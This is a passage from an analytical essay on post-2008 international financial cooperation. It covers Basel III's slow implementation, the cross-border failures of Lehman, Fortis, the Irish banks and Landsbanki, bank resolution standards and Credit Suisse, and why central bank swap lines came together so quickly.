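The slowest work was on the rules themselves, and bank capital is the best example. Before the crisis, banks had too little of their own money to cover their losses. But in London, the G20 leaders agreed not to raise capital requirements until recovery was assured. A bank that suddenly needs more capital can comply by lending less, which would have made the recession worse.

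The Basel Committee prepared the new rules, known as Basel III. G20 leaders approved them in Seoul in November 2010, and the committee published the text the next month. The political scientist Daniel Drezner writes that the negotiations took two years, compared with more than six for Basel II, and calls this "extraordinarily brief" (Drezner (2012), in *The Irony of Global Economic Governance*).

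Basel III sets capital requirements as a share of a bank's risk-weighted assets. A €100,000 mortgage with a weight of 35% counts as €35,000, while a riskier loan may count in full. Basel III raised the minimum for common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. It also added a 2.5% buffer that a bank can use in bad times, though it then has to limit its dividends. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets therefore needed €7 billion of common equity instead of €2 billion.

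The Basel Committee asked countries to phase in these requirements between January 2013 and January 2019. The European Union and the United States both started a year late, in January 2014, and both adapted the rules. In December 2014 the committee rated the EU's version "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of its four grades, but it could not force the EU to change its rules.

The committee agreed on a further package in December 2017, which has taken much longer to implement. Large banks may use their own statistical models to calculate some risk weights, and a bank that estimates a lower risk needs less capital. The 2017 package limits how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement this way. The committee wanted countries to apply it from January 2022, then gave them another year because of the pandemic. The EU applied most of it in January 2025 but has postponed the part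 on trading risk more than once. Also in January 2025, Britain moved its starting date to January 2027.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve proposed its version in 2023 and estimated that it would raise capital requirements by 16% for affected banks. After strong industry opposition, a revised plan in 2024 would have raised them by 9% for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued new proposals. The R Street Institute welcomed the change in *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). In *Looser Basel capital rules don't mean a windfall for bank shareholders*, Koyluoglu (2026) expected the new proposals to reduce the capital that banks need.

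American regulators had still not adopted the final Basel III rules on 1 December 2026, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*). That would be nine years after the Basel Committee agreed on the package and sixteen years after the first Basel III text. Basel III did change banking, since its main increase in capital requirements has been in force for years. But the committee's members took far longer to apply each package than to agree on it, and the delay gave banks and new governments a chance to weaken the rules.

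### Who took the decisions

| Action | Who agreed on it | Who then had to act |
|---|---|---|
| G7 plan, 10 October 2008 | Finance ministers and central bank governors | Each government |
| Bank guarantees and capital, 12–14 October | Heads of government in Europe; the Treasury and financial agencies in the United States | Finance ministries, with new laws in some countries |
| Washington action plan, 15 November | Heads of state and government | Finance ministers, regulators and the international committees |
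| London pledges, 2 April 2009 | Heads of state and government | The IMF, development banks and national lenders |
| Creation of the FSB, April 2009 | Heads of state and government | The finance ministries, central banks and regulators that belong to it |
| Basel III, 2010 | Central bankers and supervisors, with approval from G20 leaders | National regulators and, in the EU, governments and the European Parliament |

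The FSB's detailed work and Basel III were the two actions most clearly designed by officials. Basel III came from a transnational regulatory network, yet it was among the slowest actions in the table to take full effect, so having officials in charge does not by itself make cooperation fast. Unlike a swap line or a rate cut, Basel III required new national rules and, in some places, new laws.

Heads of government could also act quickly when their own banks were in immediate danger. The euro countries' leaders agreed on bank rescues in one Sunday meeting, and Germany passed its rescue law five days later. By the time Basel III reached national regulators, the panic was over and the banks could lobby again.

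### Did the system work?

Drezner argues that international economic cooperation performed much better than its critics claimed, and he compares the results with the Great Depression. Four years after the Great Recession began, world industrial output was 10% higher than at the start, whereas four years after the 1929 stock market crash it was about a third lower. World trade had risen by more than 5%, compared with a fall of 25% in the 1930s.

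He also judges what the authorities did by a test from Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian of the Depression. Kindleberger thought someone had to keep markets open to goods from countries in distress, provide long-term loans during the slump, and lend freely in a panic. Drezner finds that governments, central banks and the IMF did all three between them. Many G20 members broke their promise on trade, but he reports that the new barriers affected less than 0.8% of world trade in the first year.

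Helleiner agrees that low interest rates and government spending helped prevent another depression, but he disputes how much the G20 contributed. He thinks the most important international action was the Federal Reserve's lending to foreign central banks through swap lines, which the G20 had no part in organising. All of the swap lines were in place before the G20 leaders first met, and foreign central banks had already drawn about $500 billion. He told Good Authority (*The G20 didn't help much during the financial crisis*, 2015) that without American lending, a collapse like that of the 1930s would have been much more likely.

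Drezner and Helleiner disagree less than this suggests. Drezner includes the central banks in the system that worked and names American financial power as one reason it did, while Helleiner asks what the G20 and the FSB added. But Drezner sometimes gives the larger groups too much credit. He describes the unlimited swap lines of October 2008 as an agreement among the G7 countries and Switzerland, when the Federal Reserve had made separate arrangements with four central banks.

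Drezner and Helleiner do disagree about Germany. Its finance minister attacked "crass Keynesianism" in December 2008, but in 2009 the country adopted what Drezner calls the third-largest stimulus in the world. Drezner attributes this change to pressure from economists and other G20 governments. Helleiner replies that detailed studies of the German decision explain it by domestic politics and ideas and do not mention the G20. He also cites a study of 34 countries that found very little coordination of government spending. This evidence favours Helleiner, although pressure from foreign leaders could have influenced German politicians without leaving much trace in such studies.

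Drezner's case is stronger on rules and membership, but part of it is weaker now. He wrote in 2012, when Basel III looked like a quick success and its hardest part did not yet exist. He also cites University of Toronto researchers, who found that G20 members' compliance with their main promises rose from 61.5% after the London summit to 77% after the Cannes summit of November 2011. He concedes the promises may have become easier to keep. The agreement on government stimulus had already broken down at the Toronto summit in June 2010, when several countries turned to spending cuts.

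The G20 gave large emerging economies a place in decisions that the G7 had dominated. Helleiner writes that China's leaders appreciated, among other things, American support during the crisis for a larger Chinese voice, including seats on the main regulatory bodies. He thinks this helps explain why they did not challenge American leadership at the time. The Federal Reserve's swap lines could not have had this effect, because China never had one.

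## Where did cross-border coordination fail in 2008?

While central banks were enlarging the swap lines and cutting interest rates together, the same countries often could not agree on how to handle a bank that was collapsing in more than one of them. Official inquiries later reconstructed what happened at Lehman Brothers, Ireland's banks, the Belgian-Dutch group Fortis and Iceland's Landsbanki.

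### Lehman Brothers and Barclays

On the evening of Friday 12 September 2008, US Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson met the heads of Wall Street's largest firms at the New York Fed. He told them to arrange a rescue of Lehman over the weekend and warned, "Not one penny will come from the Government." Bank of America and Barclays, a British bank, were interested in buying Lehman, but Bank of America dropped out on Saturday. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's chief lawyer, testified in *Too Big to Fail* (Baxter 2010) that by Sunday the other firms had agreed to finance about $30 billion of Lehman's worst assets so that Barclays could buy the rest.

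Barclays' deal to buy Lehman failed because Barclays could not immediately guarantee Lehman's trades. A merger takes weeks or months to complete, and anyone who traded with Lehman in the meantime would lose money if the deal fell through. The New York Fed therefore wanted the guarantee to start the day Barclays signed, as JPMorgan's had when it bought Bear Stearns in March. British rules required Barclays to hold a shareholder vote first, and Lehman could not survive that long.

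Britain could have waived the vote, or one of the two governments could have guaranteed the trades itself. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), the court-appointed investigation of the bankruptcy, describes the calls between them. On Saturday evening Callum McCarthy, chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), warned Timothy Geithner of the New York Fed that a guarantee would raise "significant issues". According to Channel 4 News' *Did US authorities try to palm off Lehman's to Britain?*, Geithner and Christopher Cox, the head of the US securities regulator, each phoned McCarthy on Sunday to argue for a waiver. At about 9:45 that morning in New York, Paulson told Lehman's president that the FSA had turned the deal down. CNNMoney (2008) quotes him as saying "Deal's off". Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday.

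Baxter told the examiner that the British government simply did not want Barclays to buy Lehman. The FSA replied that Barclays was central to Britain's payment system, so a loss there could have spread across the country. It also said that nobody had ever waived the vote in such circumstances. Channel 4 News' *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers* reports that the FSA, the Bank of England and the British Treasury all wanted an American guarantee. The Federal Reserve said it could lend only against collateral and had no legal power to give an unlimited guarantee. Congress did not give the US Treasury such a power until early October, after Lehman had failed.

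The FSA's position was reasonable. The waiver would have exposed British shareholders, and perhaps British taxpayers, to the trades of an American firm with about $600 billion of assets, when the American government would not guarantee those trades either. Cox, who had lobbied for the waiver, told the examiner that the FSA had never been unreasonable in its dealings with him. The two sides would have done better to start earlier. A New York Fed planning paper of 10 September already listed shareholder approval and the consent of foreign regulators as open questions, but Baxter said he learned only on Sunday that the guarantee was a problem.

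The bankruptcy was no better coordinated. On Monday night the Federal Reserve lent about $28 billion to Lehman's American brokerage, which let it keep trading while it wound down. Lehman's London firm got its cash from the parent company in New York, but the New York Fed learned this only after the parent had filed for bankruptcy. The FSA asked whether the London firm could also borrow from the Federal Reserve and was told it could not. The London firm went straight into insolvency proceedings, and its clients could not access their positions.

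### Ireland guarantees its banks

Two weeks later Anglo Irish Bank, a property lender, was running out of cash. Prime Minister Brian Cowen met his finance minister, the central bank governor and other officials in Dublin on the evening of Monday 29 September. *The Guarantee* (2016), by the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis, relies heavily on their memories because nobody took official minutes. The governor, John Hurley, had spoken to ECB president Jean-Claude Trichet over the weekend and reported that no euro-area plan was coming. One official remembered him also reporting that Trichet had said no bank could be allowed to fail. During the evening, news arrived that Congress had voted down the first version of the American rescue fund.

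Some of those present wanted to nationalise Anglo Irish, but Cowen preferred to guarantee the whole banking system. Officials got the cabinet's approval by phone between 1:20 and 1:50 a.m. The government promised to cover all deposits and most of the bonds of six banks for two years. Earlier that day, the central bank had drafted a guarantee that would have lasted six months and excluded the bonds.

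Trichet testified that he learned of the guarantee from the media and that other governments then called him to ask what was happening. The guarantee mattered to them because depositors could now make their money safer by moving it to Ireland. Kevin Cardiff, a senior Irish finance official, recalled that new deposits began arriving immediately. On 16 October Trichet wrote to Cowen asking that the guarantee exclude short-term deposits from other banks, because differing national guarantees could split up the euro area's money market.

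Ireland did have a little time. The inquiry found that emergency loans from the central bank would have allowed every bank to open on Tuesday. Hurley feared that news of the loans would leak and start runs on the other banks, so the extra time might have been only a day or two. The euro countries' leaders did not agree on bank guarantees until 12 October, and it is hard to blame Ireland for not waiting when nobody had offered a joint plan. But it could have warned its partners before the announcement, and it could have promised less, since the information about the banks' health was, in the inquiry's word, "inadequate". The guarantee had no legal force until 29 October, but officials believed they could not withdraw it once depositors had relied on it. The Irish Times' *What the bankers knew on the night of the bank guarantee* puts the eventual cost of that night to the country at €64 billion.

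### The break-up of Fortis

Fortis had €871 billion of assets at the end of 2007, several times Belgium's annual output, according to Larsen (2008). It was important to the financial systems of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. In 2007 it had joined two other banks in buying the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and a year later it was struggling to pay for its share. In the last week of September 2008, other banks stopped making it overnight loans.

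On the evening of Sunday 28 September the three governments agreed to put €11.2 billion into Fortis, each buying about 49% of the bank in its own country. This joint rescue, which Lehman never got, lasted less than a week. The Committee of Parliamentary Inquiry into the Financial System's *Conclusions and recommendations*, which the Dutch parliament received in April 2012, found that Dutch officials began planning to separate the Dutch banks from the group on Monday 29 September. Members of parliament debated the joint rescue on Wednesday and Thursday without knowing that the government had already given up on it. The Netherlands never paid its €4 billion share.

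On Friday 3 October the Dutch government bought the Dutch parts of Fortis for €16.8 billion. It also took over €34 billion of short-term loans and €16 billion of long-term ones, bringing the total transferred to €66.8 billion. The committee thought the Dutch businesses were worth between €8 billion and €16 billion. The price depended mainly on how much Belgium said it needed to save the rest of the group, and the Dutch side had prepared a legal threat in case Belgium refused to sell. Belgium then arranged to sell most of its part to the French bank BNP Paribas. Shareholders went to court, and that sale was not final until May 2009.

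Money kept leaving Fortis after the joint rescue, so the three governments had to do more. The committee suggested that they could have guaranteed the bank's borrowing or its bad assets, but none was willing to at the time. The Dutch authorities had also favoured a national solution from the start. They wanted the Dutch bank ING to take over Fortis's share of ABN AMRO and discouraged foreign buyers, which the committee called "indefensible". Three weeks after the first rescue, ING itself needed €10 billion from the Dutch state.

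### Landsbanki and the freezing order

Iceland's three large banks had grown far too big for the country to rescue, and the Federal Reserve refused Iceland a swap line. One of the banks, Landsbanki, had taken deposits from British savers through a branch. Under European rules, Iceland had to insure those deposits up to a limit. When Iceland's regulator took over Landsbanki on 7 October, Britain could not establish whether Iceland would pay.

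The British Treasury made the Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008 at 10 a.m. the next day. The order stopped anyone in Britain from moving Landsbanki's money, including funds that the Icelandic government or its agencies held in connection with the bank. HM Treasury's notice to firms, *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008), cited concern about action that would harm the British economy. The Treasury made the order under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. The Icelandic embassy later told British politicians that Icelanders felt their close allies had branded them terrorists, according to the Government of Iceland (2009).

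On the same day the FSA closed the British subsidiary of Kaupthing, Iceland's largest bank, and on 9 October Iceland took over Kaupthing itself. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2012), the British Treasury maintained that the freezing order had no direct effect on Kaupthing's failure. This is plausible, because the order named only Landsbanki and savers had been withdrawing money from Kaupthing's British bank for days. But a British parliamentary committee concluded that the order had made Britain an active participant in Iceland's crisis, with effects nobody could foresee.

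Kaupthing operated in thirteen countries and territories, and their authorities mostly acted separately. Germany stopped payments at the local branch, while Sweden's central bank lent to the local subsidiary. Kaupthing's bank on the Isle of Man, a self-governing island with close ties to Britain, had placed about half its assets with the group's London bank, where they were now stuck. Britain protected savers at the London bank but not those on the island, and the UK Parliament's *Report on Icelandic banks* (2009) defended the principle that Britain could not cover deposits outside its control. The island's government offered up to £150 million, equal to 7.5% of the island's annual output, to partly compensate savers.

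### Why the agreements on paper did not hold

Europe had prepared for failures like these. A large bank had a lead supervisor in its home country, which met in a group called a college with supervisors from the other countries where the bank operated. The European Union's finance ministries, central banks and supervisors had a memorandum of understanding, revised in 2008, on working together in a crisis. EU countries also had to set up national crisis groups, and Ireland formed one in July 2007, according to *Preparation for the Crisis* (2016) by the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis.

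International coordination in 2008 did not oblige any country to pay for anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010) studied Fortis, Kaupthing and Lehman and concluded that national interests were most likely to decide what happened, especially where countries had not agreed in advance how to share losses. Finance ministers and supervisors answer to their own taxpayers and depositors, so they have a strong reason to keep a failing bank's local assets for local creditors, a practice called ring-fencing. The Basel Committee pointed out that countries ring-fenced assets in 2008 despite having rules on who insured which deposits and long histories of close supervision.

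The Dutch and Belgian supervisors of Fortis had worked together for years, but still interpreted the available information differently and disagreed about how urgent the situation was.

Dexia, a bank owned partly by Belgian and French public bodies, is the best evidence that dividing the losses was the difficulty. Belgium and Luxembourg dealt with it in the same two weeks as Fortis, but with France instead of the Netherlands. On 9 October the three governments agreed to guarantee Dexia's borrowing together, with Belgium covering 60.5%, France 36.5% and Luxembourg 3%. They based these shares largely on how much of Dexia was already owned by investors and public authorities in each country. They therefore did not have to invent a formula during the panic, and the group was not broken up at the time.

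| Bank | Who had to agree | The loss or risk in dispute | What they decided | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers | American and British authorities, Barclays | Lehman's trades until the merger closed | No sale, then bankruptcy | Less than three days |
| Irish banks | Ireland, the ECB and other euro countries | Losses at Irish banks | Ireland gave a guarantee alone | One night |
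| Fortis | Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg | Further support for the group | A joint rescue, then a break-up | Five days from rescue to break-up |
| Landsbanki | Iceland and Britain | Repaying British savers | Britain froze the bank's assets | One day after Iceland took over the bank |
| Dexia | Belgium, France, Luxembourg | Guarantees for the bank's borrowing | A joint guarantee in fixed shares | Nine days after a first injection of capital |

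Agreement broke down where someone had to bear a loss and nobody had settled beforehand who it would be. Most of these decisions took less time than the joint rate cut, so speed was not the problem. Ireland fits this pattern least well, because it took on its banks' losses itself but exposed its neighbours to the risk that their banks would lose depositors.

The Basel Committee considered a treaty that would put one authority in charge of a failing banking group and fix each country's share of the cost, but thought broad agreement on it unlikely in the near future. Its members also disagreed about whether ring-fencing was bad. Some argued that the threat of it forces a bank's home country to act early and keeps foreign branches well funded. Others replied that it traps cash where the group cannot use it, which makes the whole bank more likely to fail. The committee advised countries to expect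 ring-fencing and to give their authorities similar powers so that essential services could continue across borders.

### The risks that supervisors missed

By September 2008 the authorities had few good choices left, partly because they had let the dangers build up for years. In Ireland, the government, the central bank and the finance ministry had almost all accepted that the property boom would end in a "soft landing". The Irish parliament's inquiry found that none of them had seriously tested the idea (Oireachtas, 2016). Iceland's Special Investigation Commission (2010) concluded that the country's banks collapsed mainly because they had grown so fast.

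When supervisors shared information across borders, they also passed on their mistakes. The Dutch authorities had a chance to stop the purchase of ABN AMRO in 2007, but the Dutch central bank relied largely on what the three buyers' home supervisors told it when judging whether the buyers were sound. Within about a year, two of the buyers, Fortis and the Royal Bank of Scotland, were in severe trouble. The central bank later trusted an American regulator's opinion of ING's mortgage securities in much the same way.

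Governments also sometimes failed to act on warnings. On 2 July 2008 the president of the Dutch central bank told the finance minister he was very worried about Fortis. They agreed to put the stability of the Dutch financial system first, but the ministry did not prepare scenarios or check its legal powers until Lehman failed. The parliamentary committee found it "incomprehensible" that the ministry had not done more to press the Belgian authorities during those months.

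### Deciding in advance who pays

The FSB adopted the *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes*, its standards for winding up large banks, in October 2011, and the G20 endorsed them. Under the standards, each country should give an authority the power to take over a failing bank, keep its essential services running and make shareholders and creditors bear the losses. For every bank whose failure could damage the world's financial system, the home authority and its main foreign counterparts form a crisis management group. The group meets in normal times, writes a plan for the bank's failure and agrees on how its members will share information.

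The central tool is the bail-in, in which the authority cancels some of a bank's debts or turns them into shares. Suppose a bank has €40 billion of capital and €50 billion of bonds set aside for this purpose, and it loses €45 billion. The shareholders lose their €40 billion, and the authority cancels €5 billion of the bonds. It converts the other €45 billion into shares, so the bondholders own a bank that has capital again. Governments do not have to negotiate over whose taxpayers will pay, because it is already settled that the shareholders and bondholders bear the loss.

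### Credit Suisse, March 2023

Credit Suisse was the first of these global banks to fail after the standards came in. The Swiss regulator had given its resolution planning full marks only months earlier, according to Al Arabiya English's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). But when customers withdrew their money in March 2023, the Swiss authorities did not use the plan. Instead, they announced on Sunday 19 March that UBS, the other large Swiss bank, would take over Credit Suisse.

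The government passed emergency decrees so that the central bank could lend more to both banks. The Asian Banker's *Some lessons for crisis management from recent bank failures* notes that holders of a type of bond designed to absorb losses got nothing, while shareholders, who would normally lose everything first, kept some of their money. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said she had little choice because of what a failure might do to the economy. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) recounts that she was unwilling to make Switzerland the first country to experiment with closing a global bank.

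The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) called that spring's failures the first real test of its standards on a larger scale. The review upheld the standards and, according to finews.asia's *FSB*, found that the authorities could have used the prepared plan, although the bank would still have needed temporary public money. But the FSB was judging its own work, and a plan that a government is afraid to use in an emergency has a serious weakness even if it is technically sound. Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management* reports that Agustín Carstens, then head of the BIS, called the performance of the post-2008 reforms "mixed".

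The Financial Stability Board also said that banks still need a reliable source of public loans while an authority restructures them, and that regulators still have to resolve legal problems with imposing a bail-in on creditors in other countries. It told authorities to rehearse their decisions and to keep in touch with countries outside the crisis management group. The merger avoided most of these difficulties because it did not require any foreign government to accept a loss or enforce a Swiss decision. No country has yet carried out a bail-in of a global bank.

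## Why could central banks act without a treaty?

Some responses to the crisis took days and others took years. The table shows how long each took, starting from the event that made it urgent or, for the rate cut, from the first call.

| Starting point | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas freezes three funds, 9 August 2007 | The FOMC approves the first swap line, 6 December 2007 | About four months |
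| Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | New swap lines for Japan, Britain and Canada, 18 September | 3 days |
| Bernanke calls Trichet and King, 4 October 2008 | Joint rate cut, 8 October | 4 days |
| Lehman fails | Euro countries' leaders agree on bank guarantees, 12 October | 27 days |
| Lehman fails | The Federal Reserve announces the first unlimited lines, 13 October | 28 days |
| Lehman fails | First G20 leaders' summit ends, 15 November | 61 days |
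| Lehman fails | G20 leaders decide to create the Financial Stability Board, 2 April 2009 | 199 days |
| Lehman fails | The Basel Committee publishes Basel III, December 2010 | About 27 months |

How long each response took depends heavily on when you start counting. The central banks opened new swap lines three days after Lehman failed, but they had already been running the first two for nine months. The rate cut took four days from Bernanke's first call and 23 days from Lehman's failure. The Financial Stability Board was never meant to be an emergency measure, so nobody tried to set it up in a week. Even so, the central banks were much faster than the G20, and there are at least seven possible reasons.

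| Explanation | What we would expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Legal power held in advance | Authorities act quickly under existing law and slowly when they need new rules |
| A tool on each bank's own balance sheet | Cooperation is quick when each participant can act with its own money |
| A few people who meet often and trust each other | Trusted colleagues get help first, and new personnel slow things down |
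| Shared expertise | Officials with similar training agree quickly on what is wrong |
| Independence from governments | Central banks act faster than ministries |
| Interests that coincide | Nothing happens until every necessary participant wants it |
| One dominant supplier of dollars | The United States sets the pace and helps the countries that matter most to it |

The swap lines to rich countries fit nearly all of these explanations, because the central banks had most of the advantages at once. Telling the explanations apart requires cases in which some advantages were missing.

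### Powers the central banks already had

A swap line is a contract between two central banks, so no parliament has to ratify it. The 2014 agreement between the New York Fed and the ECB is eight pages long, according to Perry's *The Federal Reserve’s Questionable Legal Basis for Foreign Central Bank Liquidity Swaps*.

One proposal during the crisis would have required new powers. Ted Truman and others suggested that the Federal Reserve open a swap line with the IMF, which would lend the dollars on to emerging economies. The Federal Reserve would then not have had to choose among those countries itself. But Sheets and colleagues, who include Truman, point out that Congress would have had to authorise the swap line explicitly. The Federal Reserve instead lent directly to four countries. Similarly, Basel III was slow because each country had to write it into its own rules.

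Legal power alone was not enough. The Federal Reserve had the same powers in August 2007 as in December, and largely the same people. *Bankers' Trust* recounts that on 18 September 2007 Bernanke told the FOMC that he and Trichet had discussed holding simultaneous dollar auctions in the United States and Europe, with a swap line to supply the European ones. That was close to the plan they carried out three months later, after the strains had grown worse and the ECB had become willing to take part. The delay is the best evidence that the participants' interests also had to coincide.

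The European bank rescues of October 2008 also help to separate the explanations. The leaders who agreed on them answered to voters, and few were experts in finance. Yet they moved almost as fast as the central banks, and Germany passed a new law within days. This was probably because each government was paying only for its own banks. The bank Fortis, by contrast, broke up when three governments had to keep supporting it jointly.

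Central banks can also create the money they lend. *An International Lender of Last Resort, the IMF, and the Federal Reserve*, a 1999 paper from the Joint Economic Committee of Congress, concluded that the IMF could neither create reserves nor make essential decisions quickly, while the Federal Reserve could create money quickly. The point about creating money held up better than the one about decisions, because in October 2008 the IMF designed a new lending facility quickly but still had a fixed amount to lend.

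### Are networks of officials enough?

*A New World Order* (Slaughter, 2004) makes the best-known case for cooperation without treaties. It describes a world in which the main actors are separate government institutions rather than whole states, and these institutions deal directly with their counterparts abroad. The chapter on how this could work opens with Joel Klein, a former American antitrust official, praising an international workshop where "frontline enforcers can meet one another and try to solve common practical problems". The central bank governors who arranged the 2008 rate cut by telephone were cooperating in much the same way, with higher stakes.

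Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, was more cautious about whether such networks were creating effective global governance. A defender of networks replied in Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), taking Verdier's view to be that members can ignore a network because it cannot force them to do anything they find unpalatable. In response, the defender listed the networks' achievements, starting with rules on bank capital.

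The events of 2008 fit Verdier's view better. Central bankers could arrange a rate cut quickly once they all wanted one. But the British regulator refused to waive the shareholder vote for Barclays, even though senior American officials phoned to ask for a waiver. The Dutch and Belgian supervisors of Fortis had worked together for years but still disagreed about how urgent its problems were. Bank capital rules are an achievement, but they were slow to produce. The Basel Committee had met several times a year since the 1970s, and it still needed more than two years to write Basel III.

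The committee's slowness also counts against shared expertise as an explanation, because the committee was full of experts. So do the governors' disagreements. Bernanke and King were both academic economists, but King saw the crisis as a correction of the banks' excesses and at first thought the American and European response was an overreaction. Trichet, a career civil servant who had studied Latin and the classics, agreed with Bernanke that they had to act quickly and forcefully. Expertise surely helped the governors understand each other's proposals, but it did not give them the same view of the problem.

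Independence from governments is a better-supported explanation. *The Politics of Last Resort Lending* finds that central banks are most willing to act as lenders of last resort when robust democratic institutions credibly protect their independence. In 2008 independence saved time, because none of the six central banks that cut rates had to wait for a cabinet or parliament. But it was not essential, since Brazil received a swap line although its central bank was not formally independent, and European governments also acted fast to rescue banks.

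### How much did personal trust matter?

*Bankers' Trust*, by Aditi Sahasrabuddhe, argues that the main explanations leave out the people involved. Sahasrabuddhe interviewed Bernanke, Trichet, King, Masaaki Shirakawa of the Bank of Japan, and many of their colleagues. Trichet described the group as a "collective brain". Several of the central bankers said that governors usually agreed informally first and then asked their own institutions to approve the agreement.

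Some of these conversations took place outside formal meetings. Donald Kohn of the Federal Reserve and Paul Tucker of the Bank of England discussed joint action while walking to a dinner in South Africa. Tucker came away thinking that the Fed was ready for it, and official talks followed. King said that arranging a swap line in 2007–2008 was much like arranging the one in September 2001 with Roger Ferguson, Kohn's predecessor as the Fed's vice chairman. He explained that you can just call a counterpart you trust.

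Sahasrabuddhe also uses trust to explain which central banks received swap lines. At least seven asked and were refused, including those of India, Turkey and Iceland. India's economy was worth more than $1 trillion, roughly the size the Federal Reserve was looking for, and its inflation was lower than Mexico's or Brazil's. But Duvvuri Subbarao, the governor of its central bank, had taken office only in September 2008. He came from the finance ministry and was outside the inner circle at the BIS, where the advanced economies' dinners were by invitation only. Guillermo Ortiz, his Mexican counterpart, had friends at the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed praised him at the FOMC meeting that approved Mexico's line.

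The comparison is suggestive, but there are other explanations. Nathan Sheets told the FOMC that India was less connected to the world's financial system. Mexico also borders the United States, and the American bank Citigroup owned Banamex, one of Mexico's largest banks. Iceland's case is even less clear. Its central bank governor, the former prime minister Davíð Oddsson, had lost the trust of several European colleagues, but the country's banks owed so much that the Federal Reserve had good reason to refuse Iceland a swap line whoever its governor was.

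India got dollars from Japan through a swap that their central banks agreed on in 2008. Shirakawa knew Subbarao and his predecessor well. This is probably the best evidence that friendship mattered, because the Bank of Japan was lending a currency it could not create to a country that the Federal Reserve had turned down. But Japan and India also had strong economic ties, so even here friendship was only part of the reason.

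In interviews, people who have been through a crisis together may give their friendships too much credit for the outcome. The FOMC transcripts are better evidence because they record what people said at the time. In May 2010 Bernanke told the committee that Trichet had made "a personal appeal" to reopen the swap lines, and that King and Shirakawa had called too. Shirakawa asked even though the Greek crisis had not yet affected Japan, and he later said that knowing Bernanke made it easier to ask.

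The March 2020 response shows the limits of the argument. Bernanke, Trichet, King and Shirakawa had all left office, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, was a lawyer and something of an outsider among central bankers. Yet the Federal Reserve and its partners moved faster than they had in 2008. Sahasrabuddhe accepts, in the conclusion that follows the chapter *This Time Is Different?*, that Powell's personal relations mattered much less because the main swap lines were already permanent. Sahasrabuddhe also writes that trust can influence decisions at the margin but cannot get help for a country that fails the main economic tests.

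In November 2009, Sheets proposed keeping a few swap lines open permanently. He warned the FOMC that in ten years the people in New York who had done the work might be in other jobs. He thought it would be easier to expand from four lines to fourteen in a future crisis than to start from none. Trust seems to have mattered most while central bankers were inventing the arrangement, and a written contract later served much of the same purpose.

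### Was the Federal Reserve protecting American banks?

Another explanation is that the Federal Reserve acted because the United States had something to lose. *The US as 'Sovereign International Last-Resort Lender'* (McDowell, 2012) argues that a country's ability to rescue others comes from the international status of its currency, and that it does so to protect its own interests. Federal Reserve official Timothy Geithner made a similar point to the FOMC, saying that issuing the world's reserve currency "comes with some burdens" and that the United States had an interest in helping.

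In *The Politics of Rescuing the World's Financial System*, Broz (2014) tested this idea statistically. Each country's share of what foreigners owed American banks at the end of 2007 alone accounted for 59% of the variation in which countries received swap lines. With other factors held at their averages, a country that owed American banks $1 billion had an estimated 13% chance of getting a line, and one that owed $41 billion had a 57% chance.

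The evidence also supported some of the Federal Reserve's stated reasons. Countries with low inflation were more likely to receive a swap line, which fits the Fed's claim that it looked for sound policies. The evidence that it favoured large economies was weaker, and trade with the United States made no detectable difference.

These results do not prove that the Federal Reserve set out to protect American banks. Broz did not have a full list of applicants, so the analysis treats countries that were refused the same as those that never asked. American banks also lend most to countries with large financial systems, where trouble could do the most damage everywhere. The pattern also has exceptions. *Bankers' Trust* points out that American banks had lent more to India than to several countries that received lines, while their links with New Zealand, which did receive one, were among the weakest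 of any applicant's.

Newman and Zaring (2013) observe in *Regulatory Networks* that international relations scholars have paid particular attention to how power is used inside networks. Power was very unequal among the central banks, because all the swap lines depended on the Federal Reserve. Its dominance explains the size of the programme and much of the choice of countries, but not all of the timing, since the Federal Reserve was ready to lend to the ECB before the ECB was ready to borrow. The joint rate cut did not need a dominant supplier, because each bank changed its own rate.

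The strongest explanation is that central banks already had the powers they needed, each could use its own tools, and their interests coincided. The fast actions all shared these features, except that some countries passed new laws within days. None required governments to divide a loss they had not already agreed to share. Trust and independence probably saved time too, but similar levels of trust and expertise did not produce fast results elsewhere. This ranking is a judgement, because there are only about a dozen cases and the advantages often occurred together.

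### Did the Federal Reserve have the legal power?

The legal authority that let the Federal Reserve set up swap lines so quickly is disputed. The Federal Reserve relies on Section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, which covers its purchases and sales in financial markets but does not mention swap lines. In a 2020 note in the *Columbia Law Review*, Perry, then a law student, argued that the Federal Reserve had no statutory authority for the swap network it built in 2008.

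The official interpretation dates from 1962, when the Federal Reserve opened its first swap lines. Howard Hackley, the FOMC's general counsel, admitted in a memorandum that no law specifically mentioned dealings in foreign currency. He derived the power from three parts of Section 14:

1. The Federal Reserve may buy and sell "cable transfers" and bills of exchange "in the open market", including from foreign banks. In 1913 people bought foreign currency by cable transfer, so Hackley took this to cover currency.
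2. It may buy and sell gold at home and abroad.
3. It may open accounts in foreign countries "wheresoever it may be deemed best" for the purpose of dealing in bills of exchange. Hackley thought that once an account existed, the Federal Reserve could also use it for other purposes.

On this reading, the Federal Reserve could buy a foreign currency and keep it in an account abroad, which is half of a swap.

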